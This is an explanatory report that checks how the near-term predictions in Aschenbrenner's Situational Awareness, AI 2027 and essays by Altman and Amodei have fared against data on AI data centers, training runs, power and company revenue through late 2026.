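# How the near-term predictions of viral 2024–2025 AGI essays have fared

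## The essays and how their claims are dated

Between June 2024 and June 2025, a former OpenAI employee, a small forecasting group and the chief executives of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, published essays predicting when very capable artificial intelligence would arrive. They posted the essays on their own websites, and the business press covered several within days or weeks. Most of the essays concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Each author defines AGI differently, and one dislikes the term. Many of the predicted dates had passed by December 2026, so those predictions can be compared with what happened.

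The best-known claims come from one argument from trends, one scenario (a single concrete story of how events might unfold), and five essays by executives. The form affects the scoring. A trend can move faster or slower than predicted, a scenario can get some details right and others wrong, and an executive who writes that something "may" happen has committed to very little.

### The argument from trends

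In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays that runs to 165 pages as a PDF, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) dates the release to 4 June. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI had fired him that April. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, so he had a financial interest in the thesis.

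Aschenbrenner makes the case for 2027 in the opening essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. He measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train the best models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms, which get the same result from less computing, added about another half. He combines the two into "effective compute" and estimates that it grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He compares GPT-2's abilities to a preschooler's and GPT-4's to a smart high-school student's. He expects 3 to 6 more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, and therefore a second jump of the same size. He also expects gains from "unhobbling", which means changes such as giving a model tools, or time to reason before it answers, that turn a chatbot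 into an agent that can carry out long tasks alone.

The yearly rates alone give four orders of magnitude in four years. His estimate reaches five only with either a training cluster costing more than $100 billion, which he calls plausible, or algorithmic gains at the top of his range. The inference from computing power to job skills is even weaker because it relies on the comparison with schoolchildren, which he calls highly imperfect.

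Aschenbrenner defines AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He gives no probability for 2027, and his wording shifts within the essay. He calls AGI by that year "strikingly plausible" at the start and writes near the end that "we are on course" for it, a few lines before warning that "the error bars are large" and that a shortage of training data could stall progress. He commits firmly only to the trend. Elsewhere in the series he is less guarded. He says machines will outpace many college graduates by 2025/26, the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027/28, and superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, will exist by the end of the decade.

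### A scenario set in 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its forecast as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, also a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project to produce it, and he and four co-authors published it on 3 April 2025. In 2021 he had written a shorter scenario that anticipated, among other things, export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. The team wrote the new scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say their goal is predictive accuracy and that they made the story concrete so that others could later judge who was right.

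*AI 2027* moves in steps of several months through 2025 and 2026, then month by month through 2027. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads its rivals by three to nine months, so a scorer has to compare it with whichever real company leads on the measure being scored. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of its five authors, summarized the plot at launch in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025). AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, which takes AI past the human level around the middle of that year and to superintelligence by early 2028. The story then has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows.

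A story like this commits its authors to less than it seems to, because they can believe each detail and still expect at least one to be wrong. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each with a 90% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is about 35%.

The year in the title needs similar care, and readers have argued over it since. It was the authors' modal year, the single most likely one, and their medians were later. The median is the date by which a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. The two come apart when the possible dates have a long tail, as in this invented forecast for the arrival of AGI:

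| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 12% | 32% |
| 2029 | 10% | 42% |
| 2030 | 9% | 51% |
| Later or never | 49%, with no single year above 8% | |

The mode is 2027, the most likely single year. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. A forecaster with these numbers could honestly set a story in 2027 while giving an 80% chance that AGI comes later.

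The real figures were closer together for Kokotajlo, whose median for when AI research takes off had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Alexander put his median and those of other team members in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the text as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that fast. The site's front page called the scenario the authors' "best guess", and in November 2025 they added a note there about the mode and the medians to prevent misunderstandings.

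### The executives' essays

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted *The Intelligence Age* (2024), the earliest of his three essays, on 23 September 2024. It argued that deep learning, the technique behind current AI, improves predictably as companies spend more on it, and that this had brought superintelligence within sight. In a sentence quoted by VentureBeat, Altman wrote that "it is possible" superintelligence will arrive in "a few thousand days", but that it may take longer. That period has not yet ended on any reading of the phrase. One thousand days from publication is June 2027, two thousand is March 2030 and five thousand is the middle of 2038.

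*Reflections*, from 5 January 2025, is mostly a memoir of OpenAI's first nine years, but two sentences near the end are often quoted. In one, Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", but he gave no date. In the other, he wrote that in 2025 "we may see" AI agents start work alongside employees and have a real effect on what companies produce. A month later, in another post, he called AGI a weakly defined term and described it as a system that tackles increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields, which is a lower bar than Aschenbrenner's automated researcher.

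*The Gentle Singularity*, from 10 June 2025, opens by claiming that "the takeoff has started" and argues that the change will feel manageable to the people living through it. Altman gave one line to each of three years, in progressively less certain terms. He wrote that 2025 "has seen" agents that do real cognitive work, which describes the present. He wrote that 2026 "will likely see" systems that can figure out novel insights, which commits him to better than even odds. He wrote that 2027 "may see" robots that do tasks in the real world, which would not be contradicted if none appeared that year.

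Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published two essays. The first, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), describes the benefits AI could bring in health, neuroscience, poverty, government and work. Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker does, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

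He thought powerful AI could come "as early as 2026", though it could also take much longer, and he then set the question of timing aside. His forecasts for medicine and the economy cover the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so they have no fixed calendar dates. He also called the whole exercise a set of guesses.

Anthropic has separately predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which is closer to a real deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives that prediction about a 6% chance of coming true, after first defining powerful AI more precisely. The original definition is hard to apply partly because it is a long list of properties, and a system could have most of them but lack one.

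*The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei's other essay, from April 2025, calls for research into how AI models work inside, known as interpretability. Developers train these models rather than program them line by line, so nobody can fully explain why a model gives the answer it does. The essay gave 2027 as the year by which Anthropic aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" with interpretability methods. This is a company goal, so missing it would be a failure of execution more than of foresight. Amodei's forecast is a strong bet that interpretability will become a dependable diagnostic tool, an "MRI for AI", within five to ten years. He also repeated his date for powerful AI slightly more loosely, "as soon as 2026 or 2027".

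Both men run companies whose fundraising depends on such expectations. Amodei acknowledged the problem, giving the risk of sounding like a propagandist as one reason he had previously written little about AI's benefits.

### Units and measures

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kokotajlo and colleagues give 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, a factor of about 67, or 1.8 orders of magnitude.

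The public usually learns a company's revenue as a run rate, or annualized revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company that earned $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion. If its monthly revenue rose steadily from $500 million over the past year, it took in about $9 billion that year. The gap between run rate and actual revenue is wider for companies that grow faster.

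Researchers measure the ability of AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the AI takes. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The same AI's horizon is shorter at an 80% success rate.

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or team's work. Kokotajlo and colleagues use a narrower version, the AI R&D progress multiplier, which covers only algorithmic progress. A company with a multiplier of 2 makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in two weeks without AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so a multiplier of 2 would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast.

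The pace of progress is the actual change over a period divided by the predicted change. If a forecaster expected a score to rise from 10 to 30 and it rose to 20, the pace was 0.5x. For quantities that grow exponentially, the pace depends heavily on the scale. If a quantity was predicted to rise a hundredfold and rose tenfold, the pace was 0.5x on a logarithmic scale but only about 0.1x on a linear one. A pace also implies a new date for a prediction. At a steady 0.5x, an event that *AI 2027* places in December 2026, 20 months after publication, would happen after 40 months, in August 2028.

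### What is due by December 2026

Kokotajlo and colleagues called their forecast through the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up its own development in the story, and they thought progress from there to superhuman ability could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they described. The claims now due therefore test whether the trends continued. They bear on the later speedup only indirectly, because it depends on the earlier steps.

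A claim about a given year stays open until the last day of that year, so claims about 2026 have a few weeks left. "By 2027" is ambiguous, but Aschenbrenner repeatedly writes "by the end of 2027", and Amodei's goal is not yet due even on the strictest reading, which sets the deadline at January 1, 2027.

| Author | Claim | Date given | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | AI outpaces many college graduates | 2025/26 | Due |
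| Aschenbrenner | AI can do an AI researcher's work | By 2027 | Not yet due |
| Aschenbrenner | Some form of US government AGI project | 2027/28 | Not yet due |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Early steps in agents, data centers, coding, Chinese policy and jobs | Mid-2025 to late 2026 | Due |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI speeds up its own development and passes the human level | 2027 | Not yet due |
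| Altman | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days" from September 2024 | Not yet due |
| Altman | Agents join the workforce and change company output | 2025 ("may") | Due |
| Altman | Systems that figure out novel insights | 2026 ("will likely") | Due |
| Altman | Robots that do real-world tasks | 2027 ("may") | Not yet due |
| Amodei | Powerful AI | "As early as 2026" | Earliest date, no deadline |
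| Amodei | Interpretability detects most model problems | By 2027 (company goal) | Not yet due |

Some claims with later dates can be checked before those dates. Aschenbrenner predicts that computing power will grow by half an order of magnitude a year, and anyone with the figures can check that rate at any time before 2027 ends.

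## Whether the computing power was built on time

The third part of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, on the race to a trillion-dollar cluster, forecasts the size of the largest training cluster and how much the world will invest in AI each year. A cluster is a group of chips wired together to work on the same training run. He estimates that the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 had about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and predicts that the largest cluster will grow tenfold every two years from there. One H100-equivalent is the quantity of any chip that does as much arithmetic per second as one H100, the Nvidia chip that most AI companies were buying when he wrote.

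| Year | Largest training cluster, in H100-equivalents | Power | Cost of the cluster | World AI investment that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Billions of dollars | $150 billion |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | Tens of billions | $500 billion |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 gigawatts | Hundreds of billions | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 gigawatts | More than $1 trillion | $8 trillion |

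The figures are round and the dates are approximate. Power rises in proportion to the number of chips because Aschenbrenner assumes that every H100-equivalent uses about 1 kilowatt. The 2030 cluster would use more than a fifth of the electricity the United States now produces.

Kokotajlo and colleagues made narrower claims in *AI 2027*. By late 2025 in their story, OpenBrain has a public model trained with 10^27 FLOP, 50 times as much as GPT-4, and is building data centers that will be able to train a model with 10^28 FLOP. One footnote describes linked campuses with a total of 2.5 million H100-equivalents and 2 gigawatts of power, and another allows 150 days for the training run.

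Scorecards often merge the money companies have committed, the capacity they have running, and the computing power they use in one training run. Stargate, OpenAI's joint venture with Oracle and SoftBank, shows how much these can differ. Quartz (2026) put its planned capacity at about 7 gigawatts and the estimated investment at more than $400 billion. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, listed eight Stargate sites in June 2026, and only the one in Abilene, Texas, had chips running. OpenAI then trained its GPT-6 Astra model in Texas on just over 100,000 chips, with roughly a quarter of Abilene's current computing power.

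### Spending

Aschenbrenner's table lists investment of $150 billion for 2024 and $500 billion for 2026. Actual investment in 2026 has reached that level and probably passed it. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $224 billion on capital expenditure in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, and company guidance pointed to $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026, according to Quartz.

The comparison is loose because the four companies' totals include Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and leave out every other builder, among them Oracle, SpaceX and the Chinese companies. But a broader estimate points the same way. Epoch AI describes AI capital expenditure as already approaching $1 trillion a year. Its *AI data centers* puts US investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share.

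The four companies' spending grew a little more slowly than he forecast. It rose by a factor of 2.7 to 3.1 between 2024 and 2026, while his figures rise by a factor of 3.3. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 0.8 to 0.95 times the pace he forecast. Spending was still higher than his figures because it started from a higher level.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of $2 trillion in investment for 2028 can't be checked yet, but it looks harder to reach. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure at five large companies (the same four plus Oracle) would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. To keep building after that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or run down their savings. Epoch AI's analysts do not expect a lack of money to stop the leading AI companies soon, and in an August case study of Anthropic they concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate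 obstacle. They are more doubtful about the industry as a whole, because building faster when spending is already nearly $1 trillion a year would require what they call "dramatic economic changes". The consultancy McKinsey, which Quartz also cites, estimated that data centers will need $5.2 trillion of investment in total by 2030, while Aschenbrenner forecast $8 trillion for 2030 alone.

### Capacity that is running

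The cluster projected for 2024 was built on time. Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, reached about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. For 2026, the table below compares the number of chips that the five largest sites Epoch AI listed in late November could power, at Aschenbrenner's 1 kilowatt per chip, with Epoch AI's own estimate of their computing capacity.

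| Site | Power for computing hardware | H100-equivalents at 1 kilowatt each | Epoch AI's estimate of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 megawatts | 1,246,000 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 megawatts | 1,037,000 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 megawatts | 824,000 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 megawatts | 676,000 | 770,000 |
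| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 megawatts | 636,000 | 769,000 |

At 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, Abilene's 824 megawatts would support 824,000 H100-equivalents, a little short of the million on the 2026 step. Epoch AI's estimate is 1,019,000, which reaches that step. The estimate is higher because Abilene uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which each do about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100 without using 2.5 times the power. The site needs only about 0.8 kilowatts of hardware power per H100-equivalent.

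Newer chips do not always provide more computing power per watt. Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium 2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt, and its New Carlisle site needs nearly 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity. Ranking AI companies by gigawatts therefore gives a different order from ranking them by computing power.

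The conversion also depends on whether power for cooling is counted. Epoch AI's power figures cover only the computing hardware, and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies them by 1.2 to 1.4 to get the power of the whole facility. That puts Abilene at about 1.0 to 1.15 gigawatts. If Aschenbrenner's kilowatt includes cooling, his rule gives 1.0 to 1.15 million H100-equivalents, very near Epoch AI's figure. At the $29 billion per gigawatt of facility power that Epoch AI (2025) gives as typical, Abilene cost roughly $30 billion, which is consistent with the tens of billions Aschenbrenner predicted.

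The growth rate also matches Aschenbrenner's projections, which imply 3.2-fold growth a year. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months. But the data are too imprecise to establish so close a match. The trend rests on ten observations, and when Epoch AI varied them within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

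Estimates for individual sites are uncertain as well. Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's power at 946 megawatts in early November, below New Carlisle's, and at 1,246 megawatts by late November. Its estimate of the site's chips stayed near 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a figure that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) also gives, so the jump looks more like a revision than new construction.

Some projects have fallen behind schedule. In June, Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus to have about a million H100-equivalents by October and Abilene to have as many by November. Abilene reached that level, but Prometheus was still at 770,000 in late November. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was supposed to have 990,000 by mid-November but had not entered the top five.

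Aschenbrenner's prediction for 2028, a cluster with 10 million H100-equivalents and 10 gigawatts of power, is much further from being met than his 2026 prediction was with the same amount of time left. Epoch AI expects no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then 3.7 million H100-equivalents at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site it tracks by planned power, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts that year. A company could get closer by linking several campuses into one cluster, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, but so far companies have shown this only at smaller scales.

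These figures are for whole sites, while Aschenbrenner's predictions are for training clusters. A company can split a site between training, experiments and serving customers, or rent part of it out. SpaceX, which now owns Colossus 2, said in a share-sale filing quoted by Willison (2026) that it was training Grok 5 there. It also disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at the two Memphis sites. So the world's largest site has passed the size Aschenbrenner predicted for 2026, but it may not contain a training cluster that large.

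### The largest training runs

Training runs grew more slowly than data centers in 2025. The largest run Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is about half the compute that *AI 2027* describes for OpenBrain's public model in late 2025.

The size of the miss depends on the starting point. Measured from GPT-4 on a logarithmic scale, Grok 4 covers about 82% of the distance to 10^27. There was very little growth after the scenario's publication in April 2025, because OpenAI had already released the very large GPT-4.5 that February. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, used the later starting point in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They judged growth in computing power to be mostly on pace, with the largest training run as the possible exception. Their best guess was that no single run had used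 more computing power than GPT-4.5's, but they stressed that companies disclose little and that their uncertainty was extremely wide.

The companies had enough chips for larger training runs in 2025 but mostly chose not to do them. OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that companies were using a great deal of computing power for experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long, expensive run. They also had reason to wait because xAI had trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, and testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

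A training run also costs little compared with the data centers. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. That cost is about 0.1% of what the four big technology companies invested in 2025, and Abilene's hardware would use that much electricity in 16 days at full power. Even a doubling of capital expenditure therefore wouldn't show how large the next training run will be.

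The February judgement about GPT-4.5 no longer holds. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said it had trained the model in its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That run must have been larger than the one for GPT-4.5, also an OpenAI model, unless the company was counting chips rather than operations. The release also matched Epoch AI's forecast, made after GPT-5, that GPT-6 would probably need more computing power than GPT-4.5.

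Astra's training compute can only be roughly estimated from the chip count. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell model, so 100,000 of them make about 250,000 H100-equivalents. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, which then had about 370,000 H100-equivalents, could have done around 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. At that rate, Astra's chips could have done about 47 in the same time, or 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If OpenAI trained Astra for half as long, the total would be about the same as Grok 4's.

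On that estimate, a public model reached roughly 10^27 FLOP in September 2026, 17 months after *AI 2027* was published. The scenario predicted it would take 8 months, so progress was about 0.5x the predicted pace. Another company may have reached that level earlier in 2026 without disclosing it, which would raise the pace.

Aschenbrenner's prediction fits the same numbers better, because he predicted a rate of growth and started from GPT-4. The largest training run grew by about 1.7 orders of magnitude in the three and a half years between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and that of Astra. That is almost exactly the half an order of magnitude a year he predicted, or about 0.4 if Astra's run was the shorter one. Epoch AI gives a faster trend of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, but its average starts in 2020, before he wrote.

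His predictions of cluster size look less accurate when compared with a known training run. OpenAI trained Astra on the equivalent of 250,000 H100s, a quarter of the million he expected for 2026. At the growth rate he predicted, that puts OpenAI a little over a year behind. OpenAI may yet close that gap. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that 400,000 chips would come online for what follows Astra, which would equal a million H100s if they are also Blackwells. Grok 5 could already have used a larger cluster than Astra, but SpaceX's statement that it was training the model at Colossus 2 does not show how many of the site's chips it used.

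*AI 2027*'s other claim, that data centers would be able to support a 10^28 FLOP training run, is close to true as a statement about capacity. Such a run takes 500 times the compute used to train GPT-4. When Lee wrote in December 2025, Fairwater Atlanta could supply 23 times GPT-4's training compute each month, so the run would have taken almost two years. Colossus 2 now has four times the capacity that Fairwater Atlanta had then, so at the same efficiency it could finish in about five and a half months, close to the five that *AI 2027* allowed. But SpaceX would have to stop everything else at the site, including the work of a tenant paying more than a billion dollars a month, and no company is known to have attempted a run anywhere near that size. The capacity arrived roughly a year after the date of the chapter that contains the claim, but it is hard to call that late, because the scenario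 said only that the data centers could support the run "once" they were operating.

### Power and natural gas

Aschenbrenner expected electric power to limit the buildout more than chip supply would, and he named natural gas as the fastest way for the United States to add power. He calculated that the shale fields in and around Pennsylvania already produced enough gas to run a 100-gigawatt cluster. He saw the technology companies' climate pledges as an obstacle.

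Power did become scarce. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach credits Aschenbrenner with spotting the problem about six months before the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie published its headline figures. Dubach reports that the wait for the largest gas turbines reached six years and that manufacturers had sold their output through 2027. Data centers drew 22% more grid power in 2025 than the year before.

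The evidence is weaker for the stronger claim that power was the *main* constraint. If it had been, the largest sites should have fallen behind the predicted schedule, and through 2026 they did not. Epoch AI found that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. Computing capacity has doubled faster because each generation of chips does more computation per watt. That gain eased the power shortage, but calculations that assume a fixed kilowatt per chip leave it out.

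Other shortages mattered as well. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, expected xAI's Colossus 2 data center to be ready for its chips, which Nvidia had already allotted, but xAI still had to find the money. By September 2026 PC Gamer was blaming AI for a worldwide shortage of memory chips. Power still mattered, since builders chose locations partly by where they could get it, but these other shortages mean the claim earns only partial credit for 2026. Full credit would require evidence such as large numbers of finished chips sitting idle for lack of electricity.

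He was right that AI companies would turn to gas. Lockwood's notes describe the first Colossus cluster as powered almost exclusively by natural gas, given its position near a 1.1-gigawatt gas plant. Turbine order books are full, which suggests that companies across the industry are also turning to gas. But his argument dealt mostly with whether there was enough gas in the ground, and the shortage turned out to be in the turbines that burn it. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so a company that ordered a large turbine at the longest lead times would have its building ready four years before its power plant.

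## Revenue and valuation in company accounts

AI companies can keep building at this rate only if customers pay enough for the results, and both Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* forecast that revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private until Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so most of the evidence is run rates. Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, complained in April 2026 that these were "not exactly what investors need to know".

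### The $100 billion forecast

In the essay with his cluster forecasts, Aschenbrenner predicted that "a big tech company (Google, Microsoft, Meta, etc.)" would "hit a $100B revenue run rate from AI" in mid-2026. OpenAI's run rate had doubled in six months, to $2 billion in February 2024. He supposed that the figure would reach $10 billion in early 2025 and keep doubling every six months, an extrapolation he called very naive. His assumptions give a slightly later date, since a run rate of $10 billion in January 2025 would reach $80 billion in July 2026 and $100 billion about two months after that.

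The wording shows that he meant one large, established company, but graders have not always read it that way. In March 2026 one reviewer called the forecast his clearest miss because the most generous count was about $60 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic were each at about $30 billion or less at the time, so the $60 billion almost certainly did not come from either company alone.

The combined total then grew quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic at $65 billion by the end of July and OpenAI at more than $40 billion in August. It also cites an estimate of $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry in June. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the combined total reached $100 billion in July.

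| Reading of the forecast | Run rate around mid-2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One company | $65 billion (Anthropic) | Missed |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | About $100 billion | Met within weeks |
| The whole industry | About $175 billion | Met |

The firms Aschenbrenner named almost certainly fell short of $100 billion too. Subtracting OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from the industry estimate leaves less than $100 billion for all other sellers combined. Google or Microsoft could have reached $100 billion only by counting resales of other companies' models.

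His predicted growth rate was more accurate than his predicted date. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at about $6 billion at the start of 2025 and nearly $50 billion at the end of September 2026, a doubling about every seven months. Combined revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic took a little under five months to double. The forecast for a single company failed largely because OpenAI started 2025 at $6 billion instead of $10 billion.

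### How the companies count revenue

Customers can buy AI models directly from the developer or through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keeps part of the price. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Anthropic records the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. On some of its partner sales, OpenAI records only the part it keeps as revenue. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives revenue of $100 and OpenAI's gives $80, although either company would end up with $80.

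This difference misled investors in the autumn of 2026. News reports in September put OpenAI's run rate at $70 billion, counting partner sales in full. On OpenAI's usual net basis, it was about $50 billion. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that AI stocks fell when the lower number came out.

The accounting method affects which company had more revenue. Todd gives Anthropic about $65 billion in September, well above OpenAI's $50 billion after partners' shares are deducted but slightly below its $70 billion before. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much of Anthropic's figure goes to partners. If the fraction were the same as OpenAI's, about 29%, Anthropic's revenue after the deduction would be about $46 billion.

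Aschenbrenner's forecast fails for a single company whether sales are counted in full or net. The result for OpenAI and Anthropic combined is less certain, because the usual total adds Anthropic's full sales to OpenAI's net sales. If the same 29% is deducted from both companies' full sales, their combined run rate in midsummer was about $86 billion, which is below the forecast. Without the deduction, it was about $121 billion, well above the forecast.

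OpenAI booked $6.7 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to about $27 billion a year, yet by August its run rate had passed $40 billion. Much of that gap was real growth, since FutureSearch reports that sales rose more than 20% in July alone. Some of it may come from how OpenAI calculates its run rate. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) explains that the company combines its income from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. A few weeks of heavy use can raise the figure even if customers don't keep it up.

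### The revenue path in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* forecast a revenue run rate for OpenBrain of $18 billion at the end of 2025, $38 billion in September 2026 and $55 billion at the end of 2026. It forecast total revenue of $35 billion for calendar year 2026. The table compares these forecasts with figures for both real companies, using each company's own accounting method.

| Measure | OpenBrain (forecast) | OpenAI (net) | Anthropic (partner sales in full) |
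|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | $9 billion |
| Run rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $50 billion | About $65 billion |
| Total revenue, 2026 | $35 billion | About $35 billion (estimate) | $46 billion or more (estimate) |
| Run rate, end of 2026 | $55 billion | About $50 billion (November) | About $65 billion (September) |

The OpenAI estimate adds a fourth quarter at the current run rate to the $22.4 billion the company booked in the first three. The Anthropic estimate assumes smooth growth between the company's reported run rates of $9 billion at the start of the year, $30 billion in early April and $65 billion at the end of July, and no growth after that.

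The forecast for September 2026 was too low whichever accounting method is used. OpenAI exceeded it under the stricter method, and Anthropic would have exceeded it even after deducting 40% of its reported revenue as partners' share. OpenBrain's run rate was forecast to grow 2.1-fold between the end of 2025 and September 2026. OpenAI's grew 2.5-fold, about 1.2x the predicted pace on a logarithmic scale. Using Anthropic's run rate for September 2026 instead gives 1.6x, but that comparison mixes two accounting methods.

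The end-of-year forecast is closer. OpenAI will miss $55 billion unless its sales pick up in December. Anthropic passed that level in the summer by its own count, but on a net basis its revenue might still have been below $55 billion in September.

*Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a page on the prediction market Manifold, lists the calendar-year figure as $45 billion, but the scenario's own page now shows $35 billion. OpenAI would about match the lower figure and fall short of the higher one. Anthropic would exceed both, though the higher one only narrowly if its sales stopped growing in July.

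When the scenario came out, some readers thought its revenue growth was far too steep. *Comments on “AI 2027”*, a critique of the scenario, called $140 billion in revenue for OpenAI in 2027 implausible because OpenAI's own forecast didn't pass $125 billion until 2029. It also noted that the model behind the scenario's forecast assumed 27 million paying subscribers in April 2025, when OpenAI had 20 million. The 2027 figure can't be checked yet. But OpenBrain need not be OpenAI, so its revenue could exceed OpenAI's forecast, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI on reported run rate in April 2026.

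The model came from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on parts of the scenario. Its *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) described how OpenAI could reach a run rate of about $100 billion by mid-2027. Consumer sales would grow from $3.8 billion to $14.5 billion and enterprise software from $2.3 billion to $17.4 billion. Revenue from agents would grow from $0.5 billion to $62.6 billion, about two thirds of the total.

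The deadline is more than six months away, but FutureSearch's expectation that agents would drive growth already looks right. You and Bye link the acceleration in 2026 to coding agents, which they think became useful enough for a much larger market around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. FutureSearch had expected the money to come from OpenAI's agents, but much of it has come from Anthropic's.

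### Slower growth and continuing losses

In August, You and Bye saw early signs of slower growth. The two companies' combined run rate had nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. That was still faster than in 2025, and they warn that the dates and amounts are too uncertain to take the calculation literally.

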